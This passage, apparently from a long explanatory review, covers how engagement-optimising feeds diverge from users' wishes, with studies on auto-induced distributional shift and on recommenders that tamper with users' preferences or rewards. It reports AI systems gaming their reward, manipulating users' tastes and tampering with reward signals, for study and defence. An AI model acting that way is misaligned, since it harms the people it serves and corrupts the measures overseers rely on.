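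Some of this evidence is weak. BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen 13% in the first half of 2018, so Peretti had a grievance. Party staff had a reason to blame Facebook for their own tactics. The link between negative comments and clicks is a correlation. A Facebook spokesman pointed out that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the site existed.

Tests of changes to the algorithm are better evidence. Facebook's ranking gave a post extra credit if the system predicted that people further down a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it. In early tests, reducing this credit for political and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made the change for those topics in spring 2020. Staff then proposed extending the change to other posts. Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea, but an employee who briefed him wrote that the company wouldn't launch it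 "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". Facebook had introduced MSI two years earlier as a proxy for wellbeing, and was now rejecting improvements because they might lower it.

By 2019, Facebook staff had found that posts with many "angry" reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation and low-quality news, according to Platformer's *The Facebook Papers' missing piece*. The company had already cut the weight of an angry reaction from 5 points to 1.5, and in 2020 it decided on zero. Staff had also considered 0.5, and asked the communications team which number would be easier to defend in public. For countries at risk of violence, staff designed an experiment to test three ways of slowing viral posts without judging what the posts said. The internal plan, *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, assigned 3% of users in most of the highest-risk countries to the changes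 and 1% to a control group for a month.

Facebook also used surveys, as YouTube had. *Using Surveys to Make News Feed More Personal* (2019) describes how the company asked people which links were worth their time, then extended the question to photos and videos three months later.

None of this implies that people would be happier without ranking. In February 2018 a Facebook researcher all but switched it off for 0.05% of users. Techdirt's *When Facebook Turned Off Its News Feed Algorithm* (2021) reports that their experience got worse, although Facebook made more money. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, includes a leaked employee presentation from that May, which described the evidence for ranking as nearly universal. The employee's concern was that because good ranking hides posts from people you barely know, adding them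 as friends has no downside, and being someone's friend on Facebook comes to mean very little.

### An outside test on Twitter

In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users for an outside audit of the platform's algorithm, published as *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023). A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the algorithm would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed, which Twitter would have shown with ranking switched off. Participants then rated the tweets in random order, reporting the emotions each one expressed, the emotions it made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

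The table shows the difference between the two feeds in standard deviations, which measure how much ratings vary from tweet to tweet. By a common convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 is a medium one. Positive numbers mean the algorithm's feed scored higher.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader, all tweets | +0.27 |
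| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader's view of their own side | +0.08 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

The last two rows are the most direct evidence on whether engagement is a poor measure. Twitter's internal tests had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than without it. But people said they wanted the tweets it chose only slightly more than the latest tweets from accounts they followed, and they wanted its political tweets less. Engagement was therefore a poor guide to which political tweets people said they wanted, and barely useful overall. The algorithm also raised readers' happiness slightly, by 0.12, so it was not simply selecting tweets that made people unhappy.

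Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the same tweets. They scored each tweet 1 if the participant wanted more like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, and kept the ten with the highest scores. This feed was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the algorithm's. The improvement came almost entirely from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common, apparently because participants didn't mind reading them. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without such attacks, the feed became much less hostile without showing people more of their own side.

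The third feed had only about twenty tweets to draw on, half of them chosen by the engagement algorithm, so Twitter could probably build a better one. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. They rated individual tweets at one moment, so their ratings can't show whether a feed has a lasting effect on anyone's attitudes.

### Why people choose what they don't want

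People spend time on posts they would rather not see. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare this to eating a bowl of crisps at a party. A host who sees the empty bowl might refill it, which would be right if it had held salad, but the guest hopes that somebody will take the crisps away.

Their model divides a user into an impulsive part, system 1, and a thoughtful part, system 2. System 1 reacts to the current item. If the item appeals to system 1, the user automatically moves on to the next one. If not, system 2 decides whether to stay. System 2 also decides whether to open the app at all, taking into account that system 1 may keep the user there too long.

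Two probabilities drive the model. After each item, there is a probability *q* that system 2 still wants more, and a probability *p* that system 1 carries on regardless. The average session then contains 1/(1 − *q*) items that system 2 wants, followed by *p*/(1 − *p*) that it doesn't. Suppose each wanted item is worth one point more than whatever else the user could be doing, and each unwanted item costs a point of lost time. With invented values for *p* and *q*, the model gives:

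| Feed | *p* | *q* | Wanted items | Unwanted items | Session length | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 0.8 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| More worthwhile | 0.5 | 0.875 | 8 | 1 | 9 | 7 |
| More tempting | 0.8 | 0.8 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 1 |

Both changes lengthen the average session from six items to nine. A company that measured only session length would rate them equally, although one nearly doubles the value to the user and the other removes three-quarters of it. If the company then makes the tempting feed even more tempting, raising *p* to 0.9, a visit contains nine unwanted items and is worth −4, so System 2 stops opening the app. Engagement rises with each change until the user quits, which is how Kleinberg and colleagues explain why some heavy users suddenly delete their accounts.

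The platform in this model tries to make its users happy, but fails because it treats their behaviour as their preference. Greed may make the problem worse, but isn't needed to cause it. The model assumes that system 2's wishes are the person's real ones. The Twitter audit suggests that even these more thoughtful wishes aren't always benign, since people's considered ratings preserved hostility towards their opponents.

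Users could try to correct the feed by ignoring what tempts them. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, works out what this would take. Suppose a listener wants calm music while working but also loves a singer whose songs distract her. Once she starts listening, she stays for 20 minutes on average if it's the singer and 10 if it's calm music. An algorithm that maximises listening time will keep offering the singer unless she refuses more than half the time. Each time she refuses, she gives up some enjoyment, and she benefits only if the algorithm later offers something better.

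Shirali proves that, in a simplified case with two kinds of content, this effort is worthwhile only for users who look far enough ahead. Other users adapt to the algorithm's objective instead. Users may need to look a long way ahead, partly because others do want the tempting item, which makes it harder for the algorithm to identify a user who doesn't. Signalling their preference with a little extra effort, such as a click that brings no reward, greatly reduces the foresight they need. The result assumes an algorithm that already accounts for users' strategies and responds perfectly, so real feeds may be harder to steer.

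### The sleep-reminder experiment

In spring 2022, a Chinese short-video platform recruited 28 celebrities to record videos telling viewers that it was late and time to go to sleep. The intention was good, but the feed learned the wrong thing from the intervention. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) analysed what happened in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*.

The platform randomly assigned 10% of its users to the campaign, which ran from 29 April to 6 May. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the recommender added a small bonus to the scores of the reminder videos for each of these users until they had received one. Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 users from this group with 100,000 from the rest. About 18% of the first sample received a reminder, compared with 2% of the second.

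The campaign was meant to get people off the app, but late-night use rose by 14.75% in the campaign group, and overall use by 2.18%. The increase lasted for weeks after the bonus had ended. Luo and colleagues' explanation is that the recommender had underestimated how much some people liked celebrity videos, because it had rarely shown them any and so had little data. The reminders provided new data, and the recommender then showed these people more celebrity entertainment.

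The random assignment makes the rise in use hard to dispute, but the explanation is less certain. It rests on indirect signs, such as the persistence of the effect and the changes in what people were shown, and users' own habits might account for some of it. The experiment also doesn't show that the feed changed anyone's tastes, since on this account users already liked celebrities. It does show how engagement can be a misleading signal for a recommender. Luo and colleagues describe the result as a better match between people and content, and for some viewers it may have been, but someone who wanted to be asleep by two would have watched more without being better off.

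### Gains that turn into losses

*Consequences of Misaligned AI*, by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, examines what happens if a company can't include everything it cares about in the measure its feed optimises. Their example is a feed whose designers care about four things: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the wellbeing of the community. The total value is the sum of the four. Because attention and screen space are limited, the model requires the squares of the four amounts to add up to no more than 100.

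Suppose the feed starts with 2 units each of revenue and quality, and about 6.8 each of diversity and wellbeing, for a total of 17.6. These starting amounts are invented, but the rules come from the paper. The designers can measure only revenue and quality, so they tell the system to maximise those.

| Revenue and quality, each | Diversity and wellbeing, each | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.8 | 17.6 |
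| 5 | 5 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 16 |
| 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 |

At first the optimisation helps everyone, because the feed starts with too little of what the system is increasing. Past the second row, each further gain in the measured goods does more harm than good. The measured score still rises all the way down the table, so a company watching only that score would see no reason to stop.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove more generally that pushing a fixed, incomplete proxy as far as it will go eventually leaves people below any given level of value, however low, as long as some omitted good can fall far enough. The proof assumes that people prefer more of every good, that resources are limited, and that going too far in any direction leads to something either impossible or undesirable. In the example, the loss stops at 14.1 because diversity and wellbeing can't fall below zero.

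*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends (2025)* shows that a system may never pursue its real goal if it is also rewarded for a step towards it. In the paper's example, the system earns a very large reward for reaching the goal, but must then spend a long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. It can also stay at an intermediate step and collect a twentieth of that reward each time it stays. If the wait is long enough, staying earns more on average, so the system never pursues the goal. Comments on Facebook were a similar intermediate step, because they could bring friends closer but the feed rewarded them whether or not they did.

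The assumption that the proxy stays fixed fits real platforms worst, since Facebook and YouTube kept changing theirs. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that changing the proxy can work. If designers repeatedly aim the system at whatever people currently care about most, and the system wastes nothing, value keeps rising until no such adjustment is left to make. But the designers must be able to tell what people currently care about, and they must react at least as fast as the world changes. At Facebook, users were complaining about their feeds within months of the 2018 change, and the first correction to the reshare credit came in 2020.

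### How would anyone measure alignment?

Once a company has chosen a standard for its feed, it can test the feed against it with ordinary survey methods. Milli and colleagues did this with one question per tweet. The Netflix engineer who commented on Vendrov and Nixon's proposal saw no way to tell whether a feed had become better aligned. He was partly right, because no single number will satisfy people who disagree about the standard.

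Large platforms could also easily find enough people for such a test. If a company asked each person to rate one post, it would need about 480 people per version of the feed to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one for political tweets. It would need about 4,400 per version to detect the much smaller difference across all tweets.

Measuring broader values takes more than one question. In their survey of the field, Stray and colleagues use the example of a news service that wants more politically diverse recommendations to show how to apply social scientists' methods to such outcomes. In public policy, governments already use sets of wellbeing measures that combine people's reports of how they feel and what they did with statistics such as the unemployment rate. In 2021, Stray and his co-authors proposed four directions as alternatives to fixing problems one at a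 time, and the first was to develop better measures of this sort.

The engineer's objection still has some force. A company can ask the wrong question, as Facebook did when it asked about kinds of feedback but not about content. Once a predicted survey answer becomes part of the ranking formula, it is another proxy. YouTube can use the answers it holds back to check whether its model predicts ratings correctly, but not whether five stars mean that the evening was well spent. A company can reduce this risk by judging its feed on some measures that the feed does not optimise.

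Another of the four directions, informed and deliberative judgment, addresses the problem of the wasted evening. It resembles the monthly review in Vendrov and Nixon's proposal, except that people would reflect before rating how well their viewing had matched their goals. Interactive value learning would replace occasional surveys with a continuing exchange through which the system infers people's values. Shirali's result gives some support to this idea, since even one low-effort way of signalling disapproval makes a feed much easier to steer.

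The remaining direction, participation, would give the people affected a say in the design. Stray and his co-authors cite a volunteer food-delivery service whose drivers, donors, recipients and staff each helped to build a model of their own priorities. The new system used votes from these models to allocate deliveries. It distributed food better, and people considered it fairer. But the service knew who its drivers, donors and recipients were, while a social media company that wanted to consult everyone its feed affects would first have to identify many people who have never used its app.

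## When can a learning system gain by changing its users?

A system that predicts clicks can become more accurate by learning to predict its users better, or by ending up with users who are easier to predict. Suppose half of a news site's visitors read only about football, and the site's recommender predicts their clicks correctly 90% of the time. The other half read a bit of everything, and the recommender is right about their clicks 60% of the time, so its overall accuracy is 75%. If the varied readers stop visiting, accuracy rises to 90%, even though the recommender is no better at predicting either group's clicks.

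Krueger and colleagues call this auto-induced distributional shift, meaning that a learning system's outputs change its own input data, such as its users. Some of these shifts are desirable. A device that warns drivers of collisions is meant to prevent them, and doing so changes its input data. The 2020 paper is about when a training method leads a system to raise its score by causing a shift that its designers did not want.

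### Losing users and changing them

In the football example, the mix of visitors changes while each person's tastes stay the same. Statisticians call this covariate shift, a change in P(*x*), the distribution of users *x*. Krueger and colleagues describe an outlet whose inflammatory articles attract people with extreme views and put off moderates, so the recommender's measured performance improves. In concept shift, the same people keep coming but respond differently, which changes P(*y* | *x*), the probability of a click *y* from a given user. For instance, psychologists have found that seeing a false story once makes people more likely to believe it later, which presumably makes them more likely to click on similar stories. Of the two, only concept shift involves a preference shift.

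A company can easily misjudge the effect of losing users. *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (2024) models an A/B test of a new algorithm. At first, the new algorithm has not yet affected which users stay, so the test measures it on the mix of users who stayed under the old one, and the company can end up choosing the worse algorithm.

### Drift without an incentive

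Users' tastes can also drift when nothing in the recommender's objective rewards the change. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) models a user whose interest in each item is a number μ, positive for items she likes and negative for items she dislikes. She clicks on an item with probability 1/(1 + e^−μ). If the item is one that people come to like more with exposure, clicking on it raises her interest by a small fixed step, and ignoring it lowers her interest by the same step.

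At μ = 0 she clicks half the time, so her interest is as likely to fall as to rise. At μ = 1 she clicks 73% of the time, and her interest rises by an average of 0.46 steps per showing. At μ = 2 the average is 0.76 steps. A mild liking or dislike therefore tends to become a strong one.

Jiang and colleagues call an interest weakly degenerate if it keeps reaching values further from its starting point than any limit one could name, and strongly degenerate if it also stays out there:

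Weak: lim sup |μₜ − μ₀| = ∞

Strong: lim |μₜ − μ₀| = ∞

If the feed keeps showing an item, weak degeneracy follows, roughly, as long as interest above some threshold always has some chance of rising and interest below it always has some chance of falling. Strong degeneracy also requires that each change in interest is limited in size and that extreme interests keep becoming more extreme at some minimum average speed.

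They then simulated five recommenders, each choosing 5 of 100 items at every step for 5,000 steps. The table lists them from fastest to slowest drift.

| Recommender | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Optimal oracle | The items whose appeal grows most with each click |
| Oracle | The items the user likes most now, which it knows exactly |
| Thompson sampling | A bandit's random guesses at the best items, weighted by past clicks |
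| Upper confidence bound | A bandit's best estimates, with a bonus for items it has rarely tried |
| Random | Any items, regardless of clicks |

The ordinary oracle is the most informative case because it pushes a user's interests to extremes despite being completely myopic. It chooses items based only on what she likes today, so it keeps showing her the same favourites. Even random recommendations made users' interests drift slowly.

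When the pool of items grew in proportion to time, drift stopped for both bandits and for random recommendation, but not for either oracle. Adding a little noise to the ordinary oracle sped up the drift, because the noise introduced items that the user's interest in grew faster than her interest in her original favourites. Larger amounts of noise slowed the drift again.

All of this assumes that interest reinforces itself. In a simpler version of the model, μₜ₊₁ = (1 + *k*)μₜ + *b*, interest grows without limit if *k* is positive. If *k* is between −2 and 0, as it might be for someone who tires of a song, interest settles at −*b*/*k* however often the feed shows the item. The mathematics does not determine which case describes real people, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can observe interests directly.

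### Present, revealed and pursued

Krueger and colleagues say that a system has an incentive for a behaviour if that behaviour would raise the system's score. The football site's recommender has an incentive to drive away varied readers simply because its accuracy would improve if they left.

An incentive is revealed to a learner if the learner would come to act on it more often than chance, given enough capacity and training. A recommender that learns from one click at a time isn't rewarded for making tomorrow's visitors easier to predict, so that incentive stays hidden from it. Suppose, however, that an automatic process runs twenty such recommenders, compares their accuracy every month and copies the best. A recommender that happened to lose its varied readers will score well, because the remaining readers are easier to predict, and it will be copied. The incentive is then revealed to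 the process as a whole, although each recommender still learns in the same way.

A learner pursues an incentive if it actually does what the incentive rewards. The football site's recommender would be doing this if it had learned to show readers with varied tastes articles that put them off. Even with the monthly comparison, it might never learn this, because predicting who will leave may be too hard or because better predictions may raise accuracy more than driving readers away would.

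Engineers routinely hide incentives from learning systems. For example, they keep the answers to a system's final test out of its training data so that it can't raise its score by memorising them. Hiding an incentive doesn't forbid the behaviour, which may still happen by accident. It also doesn't reward a feed for keeping people's tastes fixed. Such a reward would be a mistake, because good arguments change people's minds too.

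These distinctions make experiments hard to interpret. If a complicated system doesn't drive users away, the incentive may be hidden from it, or the system may be too weak to act on the incentive. Krueger and colleagues therefore built two "unit tests", named after the small checks that programmers run on single pieces of code. The tests are so simple that a learner should pursue any incentive its training reveals.

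### Predicting two numbers

In the supervised-learning test, the system has to predict two random numbers, *y*₁ and *y*₂, in every round. It receives no information to base its predictions on. A background state *s*, which is either 0 or 1, controls how much the first number varies:

*y*₁ ~ N(0, *s*σ²)

*y*₂ ~ N(0, 1)

Here N(0, *v*) is a bell curve with mean 0 and variance *v*. When *s* is 0, the first number is always exactly 0 and thus easy to predict. Both numbers average 0, so the most accurate prediction for each is 0. But the next state depends on the system's prediction for the second number, ŷ₂:

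Next *s* = 0 if ŷ₂ > 0.5, and 1 otherwise

A learner can therefore make a deliberately bad prediction of the second number in order to make the first one easier next time. The average squared error in a round, adding up both predictions, is

ŷ₁² + *s*σ² + ŷ₂² + 1

If σ² = 1 and the starting state is 1, a learner that always predicts 0 has an average error of 2 in every round. One that predicts 0 for the first number and just over 0.5 for the second has an average error of about 2.25 in the first round and 1.25 in every later round. Accepting the higher error in the first round reduces total error in the long run whenever σ² is above 0.25. But ordinary training reduces the error in the current round, which always pushes ŷ₂ back towards 0. A learner fails the test to the extent that it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number.

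### A prisoner's dilemma against one's past self

In the classic prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate. In the reinforcement-learning test, the other player is the learner's own previous move. The reward is

*R* = I(cooperated last round) − ½ × I(cooperates now) − ½

where I is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. This gives four possible rewards:

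| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | ½ | 0 |

Defecting raises the learner's reward by ½ now but lowers it by 1 in the next round. A learner that always cooperates averages 0 per round, while one that always defects averages −½. Cooperating is better if the discount factor γ is above ½. Krueger and colleagues set γ to 0, so the learner should defect.

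Defecting is the right answer here, although it sounds wrong, because the designers asked for a myopic learner and a learner that cooperates isn't myopic. Cooperation represents a feed giving up engagement today to have more profitable users tomorrow.

The learner is a single adjustable number that determines how often it defects. REINFORCE, a basic RL method, adjusts that number to make an action more likely when it has led to a high reward.

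### How an outer loop reveals the incentive

Both kinds of learner passed when they trained alone. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, an existing method that engineers use to tune settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much a learner changes at each update. It works as follows:

1. Many learners train side by side for an interval of *T* steps. This is the inner loop.
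2. The method scores every learner and replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%.
3. It makes small random changes to the learners' settings, and training resumes.

The scoring and copying form an outer loop, a simple kind of meta-learning. In the dilemma, the outer loop scores each learner on its last reward in the interval. Suppose one learner has come to cooperate by chance and another defects. At the end of the interval, the cooperator earns 0 and the defector −½, so the outer loop is more likely to copy the cooperator. The inner loop pushes each learner towards defection, but the outer loop keeps reintroducing cooperators. The reward formula and the discount factor are the same as before.

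Failures became more common with larger populations, which are more likely to contain an unusual cooperator, and with shorter intervals, which give the outer loop more chances to copy it. Surprisingly, learners also failed when *T* was 1, even though the outer loop then uses only a single reward and so does not seem to have a longer horizon than the inner loop.

Krueger and colleagues attribute this to a correlation. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated last time too, so it tends to be in the better state. They illustrate this with five cooperating learners, one of which switches to defecting. The defector earns ½, the best score, so the outer loop copies it over another learner. In the next round the copy earns ½, but the original earns −½ because it defected last time. A round later both defectors earn −½ while the cooperators still earn 0, so the outer loop starts replacing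 defectors with copies of cooperators.

Two control experiments distinguished the effect of looking ahead from that of correlation. When the outer loop used REINFORCE on the total reward over the interval, cooperation appeared only if *T* was above 1, as expected if looking further ahead were the cause. The other control had no outer loop and used Q-learning, which keeps an average reward for each action and usually takes the action with the higher average. If the previous move were equally likely to be cooperation or defection, defecting would average 0 and cooperating would average −½. But this learner tends to repeat its previous move, so most defections follow a defection and earn −½, while most cooperation follows cooperation and earns 0.

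In 10 of 30 runs, the Q-learner ended up cooperating most of the time, even with γ at 0. In longer runs, the behaviour persisted for 50,000 steps. But it needed a contrived start, in which the learner had a false memory of having defected twice and the previous move counted as cooperation in the first round. Without that start, the learner always defected.

| Training | Failures | Failures with context swapping |
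|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no outer loop | Almost none | Almost none |
| Population-based | Frequent with large populations and short intervals | Near the ordinary level, but up to 20% cooperation with 10 learners and *T* = 1 |
| REINFORCE as outer loop | Only with *T* above 1 | Much reduced |
| Q-learning with a contrived start | 10 of 30 runs | None |

Context swapping, the remedy in the last column, rotates learners through copies of the environment. With ten learners, there are ten copies, and each learner moves to the next copy after every step. A learner that cooperates then improves conditions for whichever learner arrives next. Because the outer loop compares learners, helping another learner lowers a learner's own chance of being copied.

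Managers also act as an outer loop when they keep whichever version of a feed brings people back. But their selection is probably much weaker than in the experiments, where failures depended on large populations and frequent copying.

### The simulated news feed

Krueger and colleagues also built a simulated news feed with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step one user arrives, and a small neural network predicts which article that user will choose and puts a type of article at the top. Two numbers then change:

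Loyalty ← loyalty + 0.03 × interest in the top article

Interest in that type of article ← interest + 0.003

The simulation then rescales the user type's interests, so more interest in one topic means less in the others. The chance that a type visits is proportional to e raised to the power of its loyalty. Suppose two types start with equal loyalty, and their interest in what the feed shows them stays at 0.9 for the first and 0.3 for the second. After 50 visits each, their loyalty has risen by 1.35 and 0.45, so the first type is about 2.5 times (e^0.9) as likely to visit as the second. Its loyalty then grows even faster because it visits more often.

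Krueger and colleagues emphasise that the feed changes its users because they wrote both effects into the simulation's rules. The simulation can therefore show whether an outer loop makes the change faster or larger, but not whether real feeds change anyone. The team ran 20 trials with 20 recommenders each, with and without population-based training, which copied the most accurate recommenders every ten steps.

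With the outer loop, accuracy rose faster, the mix of users and their interests changed faster, and interests changed more overall. The user base typically shrank to a single type within a few hundred steps. A more accurate feed will cause more drift even without the outer loop, because it shows people their favourites more often, as the ordinary oracle did in the simulations by Jiang and colleagues. It is therefore fairer to compare recommenders of equal accuracy. Above 60% accuracy, those with the outer loop had shifted their users more than those without it. At low accuracy they had shifted them less, perhaps because only strong predictors can exploit the incentive. The results depended on starting with a roughly even mix of users and on loyalty changing faster than interests.

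Context swapping failed here. The twenty copies of the feed started with identical users, but the users diverged during training, so a recommender that suited one copy could be wrong for the next. Swapping mainly slowed learning when there was no outer loop, and made no significant difference to how fast or how far users shifted when there was one.

The failure also weakens the case that an incentive caused the extra drift. In the unit tests, learners stopped cooperating once they could no longer benefit from their own earlier moves, which is good evidence that those benefits had caused the cooperation. The feed experiment produced no similar evidence.

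### Later work with the same tests

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) tested whether the incentive caused the extra drift in users' interests. They rebuilt the simulated feed, ran it from 100 random starting points, and changed the outer loop to score each recommender as if its recommendations had not altered anyone's preferences. Users' interests drifted less than under the original scoring, with no meaningful loss of accuracy, so at least part of the extra drift came from the incentive. The rest did not, because a feed that chose articles at random also caused some drift.

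Their results also help explain why context swapping failed. Swapping slowed drift at first because the recommenders learned more slowly. Later it made them more accurate, which caused more drift than occurred without swapping. Farquhar and colleagues add that each learner returns to the same copy after a full rotation, so swapping only weakens the incentive.

One member of the original team has proposed giving the prisoner's dilemma to language models, in the forum post *Testing for consequence blindness in LLMs using the HI ADS*. The term "consequence-blind" comes from another post, *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, and describes a model that doesn't take into account the effects of its outputs. A model that learns to predict existing text should be consequence-blind because its predictions don't change that text, but this no longer holds once models train on text that other models wrote.

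The proposal reports no results. It favours further training with a discount factor of 0 over describing the game in a prompt, because a model's answer might depend on the prompt's wording. If a model still learned to cooperate, the proposal would treat this as fairly strong evidence of danger and a reason not to deploy the model. But a language model might cooperate only because it was imitating far-sighted people in its training data. It might also recognise the test, since the 2020 paper is probably in that data too.

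## What is user tampering, and what did its simulation show?

In the experiments by Krueger and colleagues, an outer loop of selection revealed an incentive that ordinary training had hidden. A recommender that uses reinforcement learning (RL) needs no outer loop for this incentive to appear, because its own training counts later clicks. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Charles Evans studied this case in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (released in 2021, published in 2023). They define user tampering as a recommender changing a user's opinions or preferences in order to increase later engagement. They used a diagram to argue that ordinary RL recommenders can learn to do this, and then built a small simulation in which one did.

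### Drawing the user into the diagram

A causal influence diagram is a graph showing how a system's decisions affect other variables and, through them, its reward. Squares stand for decisions, circles for facts about the world and diamonds for rewards. A solid arrow means one thing can affect another. A dashed arrow into a square shows the information the system has when it makes that decision.

The obvious way to diagram a feed is with three parts: the platform's record of what it has recommended and what the user clicked, the next recommendation, and the reward. None of these represents the user's mind. The record informs the recommendation, which leads to a new record, and comparing the new record with the old one gives the reward.

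Kasirzadeh and Evans use an example to show what is missing. Alice and Bob are students who have just joined a platform, and each has clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice cares about politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the cover photos. Their records are identical, but if the platform shows them both an article about federal politics, Alice is more likely to click.

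Something outside the record therefore affects what happens next. Kasirzadeh and Evans add it as a hidden variable, θ, which stands for the user's interests and opinions. One new arrow runs from θ to the next record, because opinions affect clicks. Another runs from each recommendation to the later value of θ, because what people read can change their opinions. A chain now passes through the user:

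recommendation now → user's opinions → later clicks → later reward

They also drew a version in which the reward includes time spent on an article, and it contains the same chain.

### What counts as an incentive to control something

Kasirzadeh and Evans took their test for incentives from Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, who had already used a feed and its users' opinions as an example. A system has an instrumental control incentive on a variable *X* if, for some alternative action *d* and under every policy that maximises its reward,

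E[*U* with *X* as it would be after *d*] ≠ E[*U*]

where *U* is the total reward, E is the expected value given what the system knows, and a policy is a rule for choosing actions. In words: leave the system's actual choice in place, but give *X* the value it would have had after a different choice. If the expected reward changes, the system's influence over *X* matters to its reward.

The man who watches gardening videos spends 36 minutes over three visits on a feed of political clips. If he were shown the same clips but had the tastes that gardening videos would have left him with, he would watch for 6 minutes each visit, or 18 in all. The clips' effect on his tastes therefore adds 18 minutes, which gives the feed an instrumental control incentive on his tastes. If only the first visit counted toward the reward, the feed would have no such incentive, because the definition excludes side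 effects that don't feed back into the reward.

Everitt and colleagues proved that a diagram allows an incentive of this kind exactly when a chain of arrows runs from the decision through the variable to a reward. The chain through θ meets that condition, but this shows only that the incentive is possible. An arrow means that one thing *can* affect another, and the true effect might be tiny or zero. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) point out in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* that a diagram can rule out such goals but cannot prove that they exist. Kasirzadeh and Evans therefore claim more than a diagram can support when they write that an instrumental goal to manipulate the user "exists".

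A diagram with no such chain does not always show that a system is safe. *Agent Incentives* proposes rewarding a feed for the clicks that a separate model of the user predicts, so that changing the real user does not increase the reward. *Discovering Agents* objects that this depends on how the company obtained the model. The analysis is reliable only if the rules governing everything except the system's decisions stay fixed when other parts of the arrangement change, and a model fitted to people's behaviour may not stay fixed. The paper lists the user-tampering diagram among the applications this puts in doubt. However, the objection is mainly about incentives that a diagram misses, so it weakens a claim of safety more than it weakens a warning.

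### Learnable and exploited

Kasirzadeh and Evans distinguish between user tampering being *learnable* and a policy *exploiting* it. Tampering is learnable if a recommendation can affect the user's opinions and, through them, a later reward that the learner counts. A policy exploits it if it picks some recommendations at least partly for these effects. Almost any RL recommender that maximises engagement meets the first definition, which requires only that the user's opinions can change and that the learner takes future rewards into account. The second requires an actual policy that makes recommendations it would not make without these effects.

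Neither definition depends on whether the user minds, so a music service would be tampering if it played someone a little opera each week because people who come to like opera listen for longer. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) argues that recommenders should not be barred from changing users' preferences, because users often consent to the change. It proposes that recommenders learn users' meta-preferences, which are their wishes about how their own preferences develop. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023), which adapts the diagram, treats an incentive as only one part of what makes influence manipulative. It adds that the incentive depends on how much power the system has to influence people, which the diagram's arrows do not measure.

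### Why remedies for reward tampering fail here

Safety researchers had already worked on a similar problem, reward tampering, in which a system interferes with the process that computes its reward. Everitt and colleagues illustrate it with a simulated robot that is supposed to push diamonds, but not rocks, into a goal area on a grid. One square on the grid sets the points for each diamond and another sets the points for each rock. The robot can switch either value between −1 and +1 by standing on its square. It scores highest by setting both to +1 and pushing all the diamonds and rocks into the goal area.

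A feed's users are part of the environment in which it acts. When the feed polarises them, it changes the transition function, which is the probability that a given recommendation leads to a given result. The scoring rule stays the same, so a click still earns one point. Kasirzadeh and Evans therefore concluded that the known remedies for reward tampering do not apply to user tampering.

One remedy makes a system evaluate every future outcome by its current scoring rule. If that rule penalises rocks, the robot gains nothing by planning to change it. This does not restrain a feed, because its scoring rule stays the same anyway. Another remedy scores the system by the rule its users would have arrived at if it had behaved in some fixed, harmless way. For a feed, that rule still gives one point per click, whether or not the feed has polarised anybody.

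Designers can instead have the system learn what its users want by treating their feedback as evidence of fixed wishes. The guarantee that the system won't distort this evidence holds only if the reward doesn't depend on the feedback itself and the feedback doesn't change the state of the world. Both conditions fail in a click-driven feed, because the clicks are the evidence, the reward and part of the state.

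The remaining remedies address false inputs, such as when a self-driving car exploits a bug in its GPS receiver to appear to have arrived. One of them rewards the car based on its own estimate of its location, so a false GPS reading earns nothing unless it changes that estimate. These remedies don't prevent user tampering, because a polarised user really does click and the feed's record of the click is correct.

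Everitt and colleagues would dispute the boundary. They suggest that social media algorithms may already be tampering with their reward if, as Stuart Russell has hypothesised, they alter users' emotions to get more likes. This assumes that the algorithm's intended task is to serve useful content. A like then measures usefulness, as a GPS signal measures position, and a feed that makes people quicker to like things has corrupted the measurement. If the goal is clicks, there is no such measurement to corrupt, so the disagreement is partly about what the company wants. Calling the problem reward tampering would not solve it, though, because the remedy for corrupted measurements works only if the system sometimes observes whether it has done its real task, and it can rarely tell from clicks and likes whether an article was useful.

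### Thirty recommendations

To see whether a learner would exploit tampering, Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a feed that makes 30 recommendations to one user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. Each click earns one point. There are five types of user, with these starting chances of clicking:

| User | Left-wing item | Centrist item | Right-wing item |
|---|---|---|---|
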